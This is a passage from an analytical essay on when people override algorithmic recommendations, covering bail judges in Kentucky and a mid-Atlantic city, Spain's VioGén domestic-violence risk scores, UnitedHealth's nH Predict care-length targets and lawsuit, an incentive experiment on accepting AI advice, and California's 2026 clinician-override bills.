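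It is not clear why these judges responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give less political cover in racially mixed places. This fits the pattern, but it is a guess. The 2025 version of the paper leaves out the racial analysis.

### When it is better to recommend nothing

Kentucky's recommendation seems to have reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes when they followed it. McLaughlin and Spiess model a slightly different situation, in which judges face worse consequences for mistakes if they depart from a recommendation than if they had never received one.

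Suppose, as before, that wrongly jailing someone carries a loss of 10 and wrongly releasing someone a loss of 30. With no recommendation, the judge should release any defendant whose risk is at most

10 / (10 + 30) = 25%.

Now suppose that the algorithm recommends jail, and that a wrongful release against this advice costs the judge a further 20 personally. The judge's threshold becomes

10 / (10 + 30 + 20) ≈ 17%.

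Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 20% after taking the recommendation into account. Society's expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 from release and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from jail, so release is better for society. But the judge's own expected loss from release is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the judge chooses jail.

A recommendation in this model informs the judge but also distorts the judge's incentives. The information can outweigh the distortion when the algorithm predicts well, but an algorithm that is barely better than guessing adds little information, and the penalty for departing from it is just as large. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations every way of issuing recommendations leads to worse decisions than giving the judge none. The damage is worst in hard cases, because a judge who is certain about a defendant has no mistake to fear and ignores the penalty.

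McLaughlin and Spiess would generally have the algorithm give fewer recommendations when judges are afraid to reject them. If the algorithm gives no recommendation in a borderline case, the judge learns that the case is borderline and can use what they know without a penalty. They argue that even numerical scores can be worth withholding in some cases, although this throws away information.

Kentucky's legislators also left some cases without a recommendation, but they chose the cases with the highest risk scores. By McLaughlin and Spiess's reasoning, they might instead have chosen cases with scores just above and below the cut-off, but I doubt that would have served their purpose.

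Judges who had no recommendation to cite continued to require money bail from about 84% of defendants with a score of 14. In the basic model, the judge and the designer weigh the two mistakes the same way and differ only over the penalty for departing from the recommendation. But Kentucky's legislators thought the judges were too strict to begin with, and recommending nothing would have left them that way.

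The case for silence also assumes that judges know something useful that the algorithm does not. Whether they do is an empirical question.

### How good judges' overrides are

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or had a phone number. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted under five minutes.

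Judges could override the algorithm for any reason. They did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention, or 18% overall. The 54% rate is surprising if judges mainly want to avoid blame, since they risk the most blame when they release someone despite a recommendation to detain. The defendants they released this way tended to have fewer earlier arrests than others with the same recommendation, and more often faced drug or traffic charges, so judges may have felt these releases were easy to defend.

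It is hard to tell whether such overrides are good because when a judge jails someone against the algorithm's advice, nobody learns whether that person would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and colleagues address this by using the court's rota, which in effect assigns judges to cases at random within a shift and period. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release just over 70% of them and others more than 95%.

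If a judge released every defendant with a risk score at or below some cut-off, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be a fair estimate for everyone with such scores, including the people whom other judges jailed. Few judges release all such defendants, so the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for different cut-offs estimates how much misconduct there would be at any given release rate if the algorithm alone chose whom to release.

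They then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so the score reflects whom a judge releases rather than how many.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. The abstract of the version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90% and 10% figures.

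The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these results, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. The 90% figure is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points, and it held up in many checks. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about preventing serious crimes than missed court dates, 91% still did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness.

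The researchers count a defendant as detained if the judge set money bail and the defendant could not pay. Some of the "harsh overrides", though still bad outcomes, may therefore be cases where the judge expected the defendant to go home and misjudged what they could afford rather than the risk they posed.

### What the better judges do differently

The better judges did not override the algorithm more or less often than the others. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance either. Only a background in police work did, with former officers about 25 points less likely to be in the better group. The group is broad, because it includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was under 90%, but as a whole it beat the algorithm by 1.5 points.

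Both groups used the information in the algorithm in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges made more use of supervision and conditions such as drug treatment.

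Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey, in which the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues call all this evidence suggestive, which seems right given how few judges there are.

The weaker and better judges also reacted differently after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually granted that release, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Yet the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to overreact to vivid recent events. Albright points out that fear of public scrutiny could produce the same pattern, in which case part of what looks like poor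 judgement is a response to blame.

### Whether courts should restrict overrides

If nine in ten judges make things worse by overriding, barring overrides would probably reduce misconduct in this city. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decision at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 incidents a year.

But a general ban on overrides would also stop the judges who improve on the algorithm, and a court would struggle to exempt them. The researchers warn that, even with more than three years of data, most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones. Override rates don't identify them either, so a cap on overrides would restrict good and bad judges alike.

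Results from one city also may not apply elsewhere. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal courts and finds mixed results when judges are compared with algorithms. In one of these studies, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score that Kentucky adopted in 2013. The judges made fewer errors than the score would have made alone, and the score's cash bail recommendations were needlessly harsh, so banning overrides in that court would have made decisions worse.

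The first randomised field trial of such a tool tested the same score in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had modest effects at most, and that judges show little sign of relying on them too much. Albright's result is compatible with this, because an effect of five or six percentage points amounts to a 30–40% change only where lenient bail was rare to begin with.

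| Court | Recommendation | Share that judges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, after June 2011 | Release without money bail | Roughly half |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Detain | 54% |
| First randomised trial | All recommendations | 30% |

These rates are not directly comparable. In Kentucky, a demand for money counts as a rejection even if the defendant pays at once, while in the mid-Atlantic city a decision counts as a rejection only if the defendant stayed in jail.

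Banning overrides would remove judges' prediction errors, but it would also stop judges from acting on a different view of how much risk is acceptable, which may be why they override. Angelova and colleagues exclude that disagreement by holding each judge's release rate fixed. It makes little difference overall in the city they studied, where the algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%. In Kentucky, however, forcing judges to comply would have raised the release rate by more than 30 percentage points. That might have been a good policy, but evidence that judges predict misconduct poorly is not enough to show that it would have been.

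An algorithm could also replace only some of the judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of judges in another dataset made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where such mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. The benefit of replacing all of their decisions depended on how one weighed jailing people against the risk of misconduct.

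Angelova and colleagues suggest building the facts that good judges use into the algorithm and teaching the other judges which facts matter. They also propose giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. This could backfire, because judges would hear about releases that went wrong but never about needless detentions, and the weaker judges already become stricter after a single bad case.

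## Police risk scores in Spain that officers may raise but not lower

The bail judges could reject a recommendation in either direction, but Spanish police officers may raise a risk rating and not lower it. When a woman reports violence by a male partner or former partner, software called VioGén rates the danger that he will attack her again. The Interior Ministry has run VioGén since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. By January 2025, police had used it for more than seven million risk assessments.

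### From the interview to police protection

The officer who handles the report fills in the first questionnaire. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the ministry order that sets the current rules, bars the victim from filling it in herself. Officers start from her account and try to check it against documents, witnesses and the man's version. They mark each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, such as whether the man had used a weapon and whether his threats had worsened in the past six months.

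VioGén gives each indicator a fixed weight, adds up the weights of those present and compares the total with fixed cut-offs. It does not learn from new cases. Officers later use a second questionnaire to update the rating.

At each risk level, the police must take certain measures in addition to those required at the levels below it. The case counts here come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

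| Level | Main police measures | Follow-up assessment due within | Active cases on 31 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24-hour contact number, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days, or 90 if no court measures are in force | 89,006 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, her workplace and her children's schools | 30 days | 14,753 |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, and a request to prosecutors for an electronic tracking device | 7 days | 988 |
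| Extreme | Constant protection in person, and intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours | 23 |

Only about 1% of active cases are at the top two levels. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that Madrid's regional government cited this share when it asked for an urgent review of the system. But a one-day count understates how often women reach these levels, because officers must reassess extreme cases within three days and many women soon move to a lower level. A police chief in Málaga told the BBC that VioGén rates nine or ten women there as extreme every month (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*), yet the ministry's count for 31 October shows none in the whole province.

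### What VioGén 2 changed

The revised system, VioGén 2, came into force on 30 June 2025 and kept the upward-only rule. After the first assessment, officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover. They may also raise it at each follow-up, when they can consider information from other institutions as well. The order's clauses on changing the level do not mention a supervisor's approval, which staff in Allegheny County need before they can drop a high-risk referral. Elsewhere the order describes officers as free to agree or disagree with the system's result, but the clauses on changing it mention only increases.

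The revision abolished the lowest of the old five levels, which English-language reports call "negligible" or "unappreciated" risk. The ministry acknowledged that the name was a poor fit, since some women given this rating later suffered serious attacks. Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry is preparing another revision of the protocol with new risk factors, which the next government will have to introduce.

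Officers can still avoid the ban on lowering a score. They may redo the first questionnaire for up to 72 hours, until they send the file to court, and only the last version counts. An officer who thought a score too high could mark a doubtful indicator as absent, much as Australia's home-care assessors can skew their answers. How often this happens is unknown. Officers can also stop actively monitoring a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent.

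### The case for a one-way override, and its cost

A raise-only rule suits work where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. Here, a woman may be killed if police underestimate her risk, whereas overestimating it leads to some unnecessary patrols and needless surveillance of a man.

The rule also gives some protection to women whom officers do not believe. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that examines the social effects of algorithms, includes interviews with 31 women who had gone through the system. One said an officer called her a liar, so she waited at the station until the next shift to file her report. Another said the police told her to go back to her own country. She reported the violence in a different city, where VioGén rated her at high risk. The rule stops a hostile officer from lowering such a score, but the same officer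 could do as much harm when filling in the questionnaire.

The argument is weaker when protection is scarce, because raising one woman's level can take officers away from another. A police union told The New York Times, in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Under the ministry's order, when a level requires more protection than the officers on the case can provide, they must tell whoever can assign more staff and record the problem in VioGén. The courts are also short of resources. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that the units that assess victims are overloaded or do not yet exist.

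A made-up example shows how a shortage of officers affects a one-way override. Suppose a police station has enough officers to protect one woman fully, and that full protection halves her risk of another serious attack, while half the protection cuts it by a quarter. VioGén rates Ana high and Berta low, but the officer thinks the true risks are 2% for Ana and 10% for Berta. With a two-way override, the officer would lower Ana's score and move all the protection to Berta. With a one-way override, the officer can only raise Berta to Ana's level, so the station splits its time equally between them.

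| Attacks prevented per 100 such pairs | No override | One-way override | Two-way override |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer is right | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| VioGén is right | 5 | 3 | 1 |

When staff numbers are fixed, letting officers raise scores but not lower them limits both the good and the harm they can do. This is a reasonable compromise if nobody knows whether officers or the software judge better. If officers were usually right when they disagreed with the software, the rule would lead to deaths, because they could not move protection from the women who needed it least to those in more danger.

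Resources also influenced the cut-offs. According to Eticas, the designers of an earlier version wanted few dangerous cases to score too low, but also wanted the number of women at each level to be in proportion to the protection available. Eticas concludes that VioGén gives only as many extreme scores as the police have resources to handle. That conclusion is too strong, because Eticas's own figures show the number of women rated medium or above rising from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021, which a fixed quota would not have allowed. Still, a cut-off that partly reflects staffing is a poor guide to how much danger a woman is in, and officers who assume "low" reflects only danger will raise too few scores.

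### How often officers raise a score

A 2014 study by Zurita Bayona found that officers left VioGén's score unchanged in about 95% of cases. Eticas cites this figure to argue that VioGén is an automated system in practice and that the law should require independent audits of it. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also traces the figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave The New York Times the same figure in 2024, but it is unclear whether they had counted again. The 2014 study predates both the 2019 questionnaire and VioGén 2, so there is no good evidence of how often officers raise scores today.

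Because officers can raise scores but not lower them, the 95% also includes every case in which an officer thought the score was too high. Officers may therefore agree with less than 95% of the scores.

Fear of blame for a wrong override probably does not explain why officers so rarely raise scores. Raising a score needlessly wastes some patrols, but an officer who leaves a low score alone may have to explain a death. In the earlier illustration, those incentives would produce many overrides. Perhaps officers usually agree with VioGén, or automation bias keeps them from questioning it. They may also hesitate to raise a score because they or their colleagues would have to supply the extra protection. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload. This fits the last two explanations, but Eticas had no data on the size of the effect.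 Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has properly studied how the police use the tool.

Officers may also feel that a low score protects them. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, expects that when the system fails, people will be blamed for not monitoring it. She suggests that people record their own decision before they see the machine's. In Spain, this would at least show how often officers disagree with a score, including when they would have lowered it.

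### Women who died after a low score

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death. The New York Times found that her neighbours had heard her screams but had never spoken to the police about them, and that Hemid had been tired during questioning and wanted to go home. The officer was allowed to raise the score but may not have had the information to justify doing so.

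The newspaper also looked at judicial reviews of 98 women whose partners or former partners had killed them after a VioGén assessment. The score had been negligible or low in 55 of these cases (56%). From 2015 to 2021, between 87% and 94% of all active cases were at those two levels, so women with higher scores were over-represented among those killed, as one would expect if the score measures danger. The comparison is rough, because a woman's level often falls after her first assessment.

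Eticas reached the same percentage with a less reliable method. It had no access to VioGén's scores, so it used court records on 126 women who had reported violence before their partners killed them between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 71 had no protection order, and Eticas counted them as women VioGén had scored too low. But judges grant protection orders and do not always follow the score. Hemid had a low score but got a restraining order. Lina, a woman in Benalmádena whose former partner allegedly killed her in February 2025, had a medium score but did not get one. Eticas's method would have misclassified both. Its finding that women without children received lower scores has the same weakness and rests on only 21 childless women.

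A low score can also influence the judge. In 2016, a judge denied Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020, her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk adequately and protect her. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes departs from the score, granting orders to some women with low scores and seeing no danger in some cases that VioGén rates as medium or high risk.

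An override rule can help only women whom the police have assessed. According to AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026), partners or former partners killed 47 women in Spain between January and late November 2026, and 34 of those cases had no earlier complaint on record.

### The ministry's reply

The ministry told The New York Times that killings are too rare to predict accurately, since they have followed only about 0.03% of the 814,000 reported cases. It also objected to judging VioGén by the scores of women who died, because some died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. These are fair objections to the 56% figure. But repeat violence is common enough to study, and the objections do not explain why, by the ministry's own figures, 14% of women with low scores and 8% of those with negligible scores reported further harm.

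The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has reduced violence, and says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. It is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to VioGén, because Spain changed much else about its response to domestic violence over those years, and nobody could ethically have left a comparison group of women without protection.

Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the Eticas audit because it did not use VioGén's data. He is right that this limits what Eticas could find, but Eticas had offered to audit the system from the inside, confidentially and for free, and the ministry did not accept. López-Ossorio told the BBC that an external audit could endanger the women on record. The ministry could reduce that risk by publishing only totals, such as how often officers raise each risk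 level and how many of the women concerned are attacked again. Those totals would show whether officers use their power to raise scores well.

### Poland's job centres, where advisers could change the category

Overrides were even rarer in Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, which did not have Spain's restriction. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that advisers changed the computer's category in fewer than one case in 100. Advisers were short of time, some feared that their superiors would ask them to justify a change, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were.

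Letting Spanish officers lower scores as well as raise them would therefore not necessarily lead them to change many more. Their job is very different from that of the Polish advisers, but overriding the computer creates extra work in both. The advisers had to defend the change, and the officers must find the protection that a higher risk level requires.

The Polish government abolished its profiling system in 2019 because of a Constitutional Tribunal ruling the year before. The Tribunal held that parliament should have specified in a statute what personal data the profiling used, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The ruling did not depend on whether advisers could override the computer in practice.

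## UnitedHealth's care-length predictions and staff targets

At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, an algorithm called nH Predict estimates how many days an older person will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Staff could recommend more days, but they then risked missing a performance target, which by 2023 was to keep their patients' total days within 1% of the predictions. By contrast, Polish advisers and Spanish officers who changed a computer's rating made extra work for themselves.

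Most of what the public knows about these targets comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman, whose four 2023 stories for the health-news outlet STAT appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The reporters relied on internal documents and on current and former employees, most of whom were anonymous. UnitedHealth disputes their account.

### From the forecast to the end of payment

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. In 2023, more than 31 million of them had Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage with public money. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Medicare Advantage insurers must cover the same services, but they review whether each patient still needs them, and they save money when a patient leaves sooner. UnitedHealth, the largest of these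 insurers, bought naviHealth for $2.5 billion in 2020. It renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer Issues.

A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses and answers to questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet into nH Predict. The algorithm finds similar people in a database of six million earlier patients and estimates the length of stay and a discharge date. It predicted a 17-day stay for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The physician Ziad Obermeyer pointed out to STAT that past stays reflect more than medical need, because some patients leave when they can no longer pay.

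The company then organised its reviews around the predicted date. A training document told case managers to mention the date on their first visit and again a day or two before the insurer stopped paying. If a nurse objected that the patient was unsafe to leave, the case manager could ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. In practice, the predicted date became a default, and staff had to act to get a patient more time.

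To extend a stay, a case manager had to recommend it and a naviHealth physician had to agree. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which traditional Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

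In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth physician cited that figure in asserting that she no longer qualified. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three additional weeks.

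### A small allowance of extra days

In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length nH Predict predicted. In 2023, it cut the margin to less than 1%. The company applied the target to the total days for all of a case manager's patients, so if nH Predict predicted 100 days for them, they could stay about 101 days in total.

One case manager had 27 patients at a time. If their predicted stays averaged 17 days, the total would be 459 days. A 3% margin would allow almost 14 extra days across all 27 patients, and a 1% margin fewer than five. Under the 1% margin, a single patient who needed another week of antibiotics would exceed the allowance. The target worked much like a limit on overrides, measured in days. Patients who left early freed up some days for others, because the 2023 target counted short stays. But short stays included those that ended with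 a quick return to hospital, so a relapse could improve a case manager's figures.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would not have made the target easy to meet. Suppose that the forecasts are right on average and that individual stays vary around them independently, with a standard deviation of eight days (a made-up figure). The total for 27 patients then has a standard deviation of

8 × √27 ≈ 42 days,

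and the case manager would exceed the 1% margin about 46% of the time by chance alone.

Managers asked whether employees who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told STAT that naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, and the company had put her on a performance plan before firing her. Her dismissal therefore doesn't show that missing the target was enough to lose a job, but former colleagues also believed that missing it exposed them to discipline.

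Case managers could also get into trouble for following the forecast. A patient who appealed usually stayed several more days, and supervisors tracked appeals for each case manager. Lynch's supervisor told her that the number of appeals from her patients was high and asked whether she was finding out why they appealed. Lynch took this to mean that she should have explained the forecast to them better.

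The case managers were allowed to disagree with the algorithm, but they lacked institutional backing and often time. Each extra day of care counted against them under the target, even when the patient plainly needed it. They could therefore be penalised for a correct override, whereas the blame in the threshold example above was for a wrong one.

Staff who decided whether patients could enter rehabilitation faced a separate restriction. Until November 2023, they could not approve most requests from permanent nursing home residents and had to send those requests to a physician. One employee said that after managers lifted the restriction, they asked staff to log their approvals of such patients in a spreadsheet. A spokesperson said she was unaware of that request. If the employee is right, naviHealth was monitoring how staff used their new freedom to approve care.

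### Who made the decision

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is "a guide" to the care a patient may need, and that physicians make every decision to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria. It says the 1% target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient. If someone missed it, supervisors looked into the reasons.

There is also a reasonable case for such a forecast. Nursing homes have a history of keeping patients too long because they earn more that way, and most patients would rather be at home. Several former employees found the tool helpful and objected only to how managers used it.

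The company's statement that physicians decide is consistent with most of what the employees described, because a physician can make the final decision on a file prepared by someone under pressure to end the stay. STAT found targets for case managers, but it is unclear whether physicians had any. No one has published how often case managers asked for more days than the forecast or how often physicians agreed, so there is no override rate to compare with those from Allegheny or Kentucky.

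### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The estates of Lokken and another patient, Dale Tetzloff, sued in November 2023. *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongfully deny care.

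The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. Press reports and social media posts often present this as a 90% error rate for nH Predict. By Potter's account, the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those patients probably have stronger cases than those who don't appeal, so we can't infer from the reversal rate how many of all denials were wrong. The reversals do suggest that physicians approved some denials they should have rejected.

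In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) allowed two of the plaintiffs' seven claims to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. He held that federal Medicare law displaced the other five. He also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process. They had alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process. As is usual at this stage, the judge assumed the allegations were true without deciding whether they were.

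The contract claims depend on a promise in UnitedHealth's policies that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore need to show more than an algorithm's influence on the staff. The targets could help the plaintiffs, because an employee who faces discipline for departing from a forecast may have little say in the decision.

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over performance, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. She did not require it to disclose the algorithm's source code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) does not decide whether the algorithm, nH Predict, made coverage decisions. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital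 more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the insurer brought in the company and the algorithm together, the increase can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

The plaintiffs have since argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review they had bought. UnitedHealth wants to reply that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September, Elkins let the company amend its answer to the lawsuit (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026) and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. The earlier timetable, in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members and required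 the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, but those dates may change.

### The federal rule on individual circumstances

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide what care is medically necessary "based on the circumstances of the specific individual" and barred them from relying on software that ignores those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which issued the rule, told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. A judge had already applied this principle in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), holding that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that the government could not let its contractors deny claims under unauthorised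 blanket rules.

The rule addresses the reasons for a decision, but naviHealth's target affected the people who prepared it. An insurer could have a clinician reassess every patient and still reward staff for ending stays on the predicted day. The passages STAT quotes do not limit such targets or protect employees from retaliation for recommending more care. To enforce the rule against an insurer with targets like these, CMS would have to examine how the insurer evaluates its staff as well as the patients' files.

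### An experiment with three ways of paying people

The naviHealth documents show what managers asked for, but they can't show how staff would have behaved without the target. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested how pay changes people's use of AI advice. They start from a simple model. A person earns γ for a correct decision, loses β for a wrong one and spends effort λ to decide without the AI. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, the person does better to accept the advice whenever

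P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

If the reward and the penalty are both 10 and the effort is 2, an operator does better by following an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are. A bonus of λ / P_H for each correct independent decision would remove this bias.

The experiment had 180 online participants in the United States, 60 in each group. They had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. Participants in every group could earn up to £1.80 in performance pay.

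| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving it independently | none | 3p | 6p, only when the AI's confidence was low |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
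| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the averages give more weight to participants who almost always made the same choice. In the flat-bonus group, the overall acceptance rate of 13.0% is lower than the rate for any of the three image types. Still, the effect is large enough to establish with 60 people per group.

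The gains in accuracy are much less certain. The overall differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be far from statistically significant in groups of 60. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, apparently because their test counts the weights as additional participants. The same doubt applies to the gain of about seven points on images where people tend to beat the AI.

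Some participants also learned to collect the bonus without thinking independently, by choosing to solve the problem themselves and then entering the AI's answer. Such answers made up 45% in the flat-bonus group, 32% in the targeted-bonus group and 17% in the group with no bonus. Some of these people must have agreed with the AI, but several admitted they wanted the money. Counting independent decisions therefore overstated how independent people were. Counting physicians' signatures at naviHealth could likewise overstate how independently the physicians decided.

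The experiment supports the claim that incentives can change how often people follow the same advice, but it doesn't show how much effect naviHealth's target had. No group faced a penalty for rejecting the AI, and the participants were amateurs who received small payments for judging images with known answers. Case managers have professional training and patients who may suffer, which could make them more willing to resist a bad forecast, but they could also lose their jobs. Holstein and colleagues caution that incentives may work differently in professional settings and over longer periods.

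Their comparison of the two bonuses may still be useful to an insurer. The flat bonus rewarded people for working alone even where the AI was better, much as naviHealth's target discouraged longer stays even when staff knew something the forecast did not reflect. An insurer that insists on a length-of-stay target could at least exclude patients who develop an infection or still need intravenous treatment, so that recommending more care for them does not count against the case manager.

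## Clinicians who overrule decision support: California's 2026 bills and the question of liability

Nurses and doctors may harm a patient by following a bad alert from an algorithm or by rejecting a good one, and rejecting a good one may also expose them to discipline or a lawsuit. In August 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill to protect health workers who override such systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September and signed a milder bill, AB 1979, the same day.

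### When a nurse disagrees with a sepsis alert

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection can kill within hours. Many hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. A protocol then sets out what staff should do, such as draw blood for tests or give fluids.

Adam Hart was working in an emergency room in Henderson, Nevada, when the hospital's computer flagged a new patient for sepsis (Matthew Perrone, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Associated Press, 2025). The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluids at once. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis, and people whose kidneys have failed cannot get rid of extra fluid. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slow infusion instead only because a doctor nearby stepped in.

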